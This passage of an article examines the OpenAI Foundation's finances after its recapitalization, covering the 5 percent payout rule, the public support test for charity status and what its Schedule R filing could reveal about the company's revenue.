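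The growing budget also raises the question of whether the nonprofit is covering expenses that belong to OpenAI's company. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the nonprofit's money was in effect a gift to the company's shareholders.

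### Why the 5 percent rule does not apply

Despite its new name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no minimum payout. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be about $8.4 billion on assets of $167 billion.

Even a private foundation would have owed much less than the full $8.4 billion or so for 2025, because the rule counts an asset only for the days the foundation held it. A foundation also has until the end of the following year to pay. Under the rule, the nonprofit would have had to distribute very roughly $1.5 billion by the end of 2026, which is more than it had committed but not far more. The full amount would fall due a year later. The rule also exempts assets used directly for charity, and OpenAI might argue that its controlling stake qualifies because it holds the stake to carry out its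 charitable purpose.

Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper for UCLA's center on nonprofit law, explains why the nonprofit still counts as publicly supported after the recapitalization, even though it has one enormous asset. The public support test ignores gains on shares, so a charity can become $167 billion richer from them without changing its public support percentage. Under IRS rules, a charity that passes the test in one year also keeps its status for the next. The nonprofit passed easily in 2024, so its status for 2025 was secure.

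Later years depend on how the nonprofit gets its cash. It gave away about $26 million more in 2025 than it had owned at the start of the year, so it must have raised money somewhere or left some of the grants unpaid at year-end. Suppose the for-profit supplied $26 million. The nonprofit's total support from 2021 to 2024 was only about $6.1 million, and a large gift from one company counts as public only up to 2 percent of the total. The percentage for 2021 to 2025 would then be:

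($5.0 million + $0.6 million) ÷ $32.1 million = about 18 percent

That is well below the one-third the test requires. A charity with at least 10 percent can still qualify by showing in other ways that it depends on the public, but a few hundred million dollars from the company would push the figure below 10 percent. Money from selling shares would not lower the figure, so the tax rules give the nonprofit a good reason to fund its grants by selling part of its stake.

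If OpenAI's nonprofit lost its public charity status, it would face a payout requirement and, far more seriously, a cap on its stake in the company. The cap for private foundations is usually 20 percent, and the nonprofit held 26 percent at closing, so it would have to reduce its stake or qualify for an exception.

### Less to learn about the business

The recapitalization made the nonprofit's wealth visible, but it also made the company's results less likely to appear on the nonprofit's tax return. OpenAI's main business used to be a partnership, so a share of its income could in principle have appeared there. The business is now a corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which reports its own profits and losses. The nonprofit has income from it to report only if the company pays a dividend or the nonprofit sells shares.

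The exception is Schedule R, which has a column for the filer's share of each related corporation's total income. OpenAI entered no figures in that column in 2024. An accurate entry for OpenAI Group would let anyone estimate the company's revenue by dividing the entry by the nonprofit's percentage of the shares.
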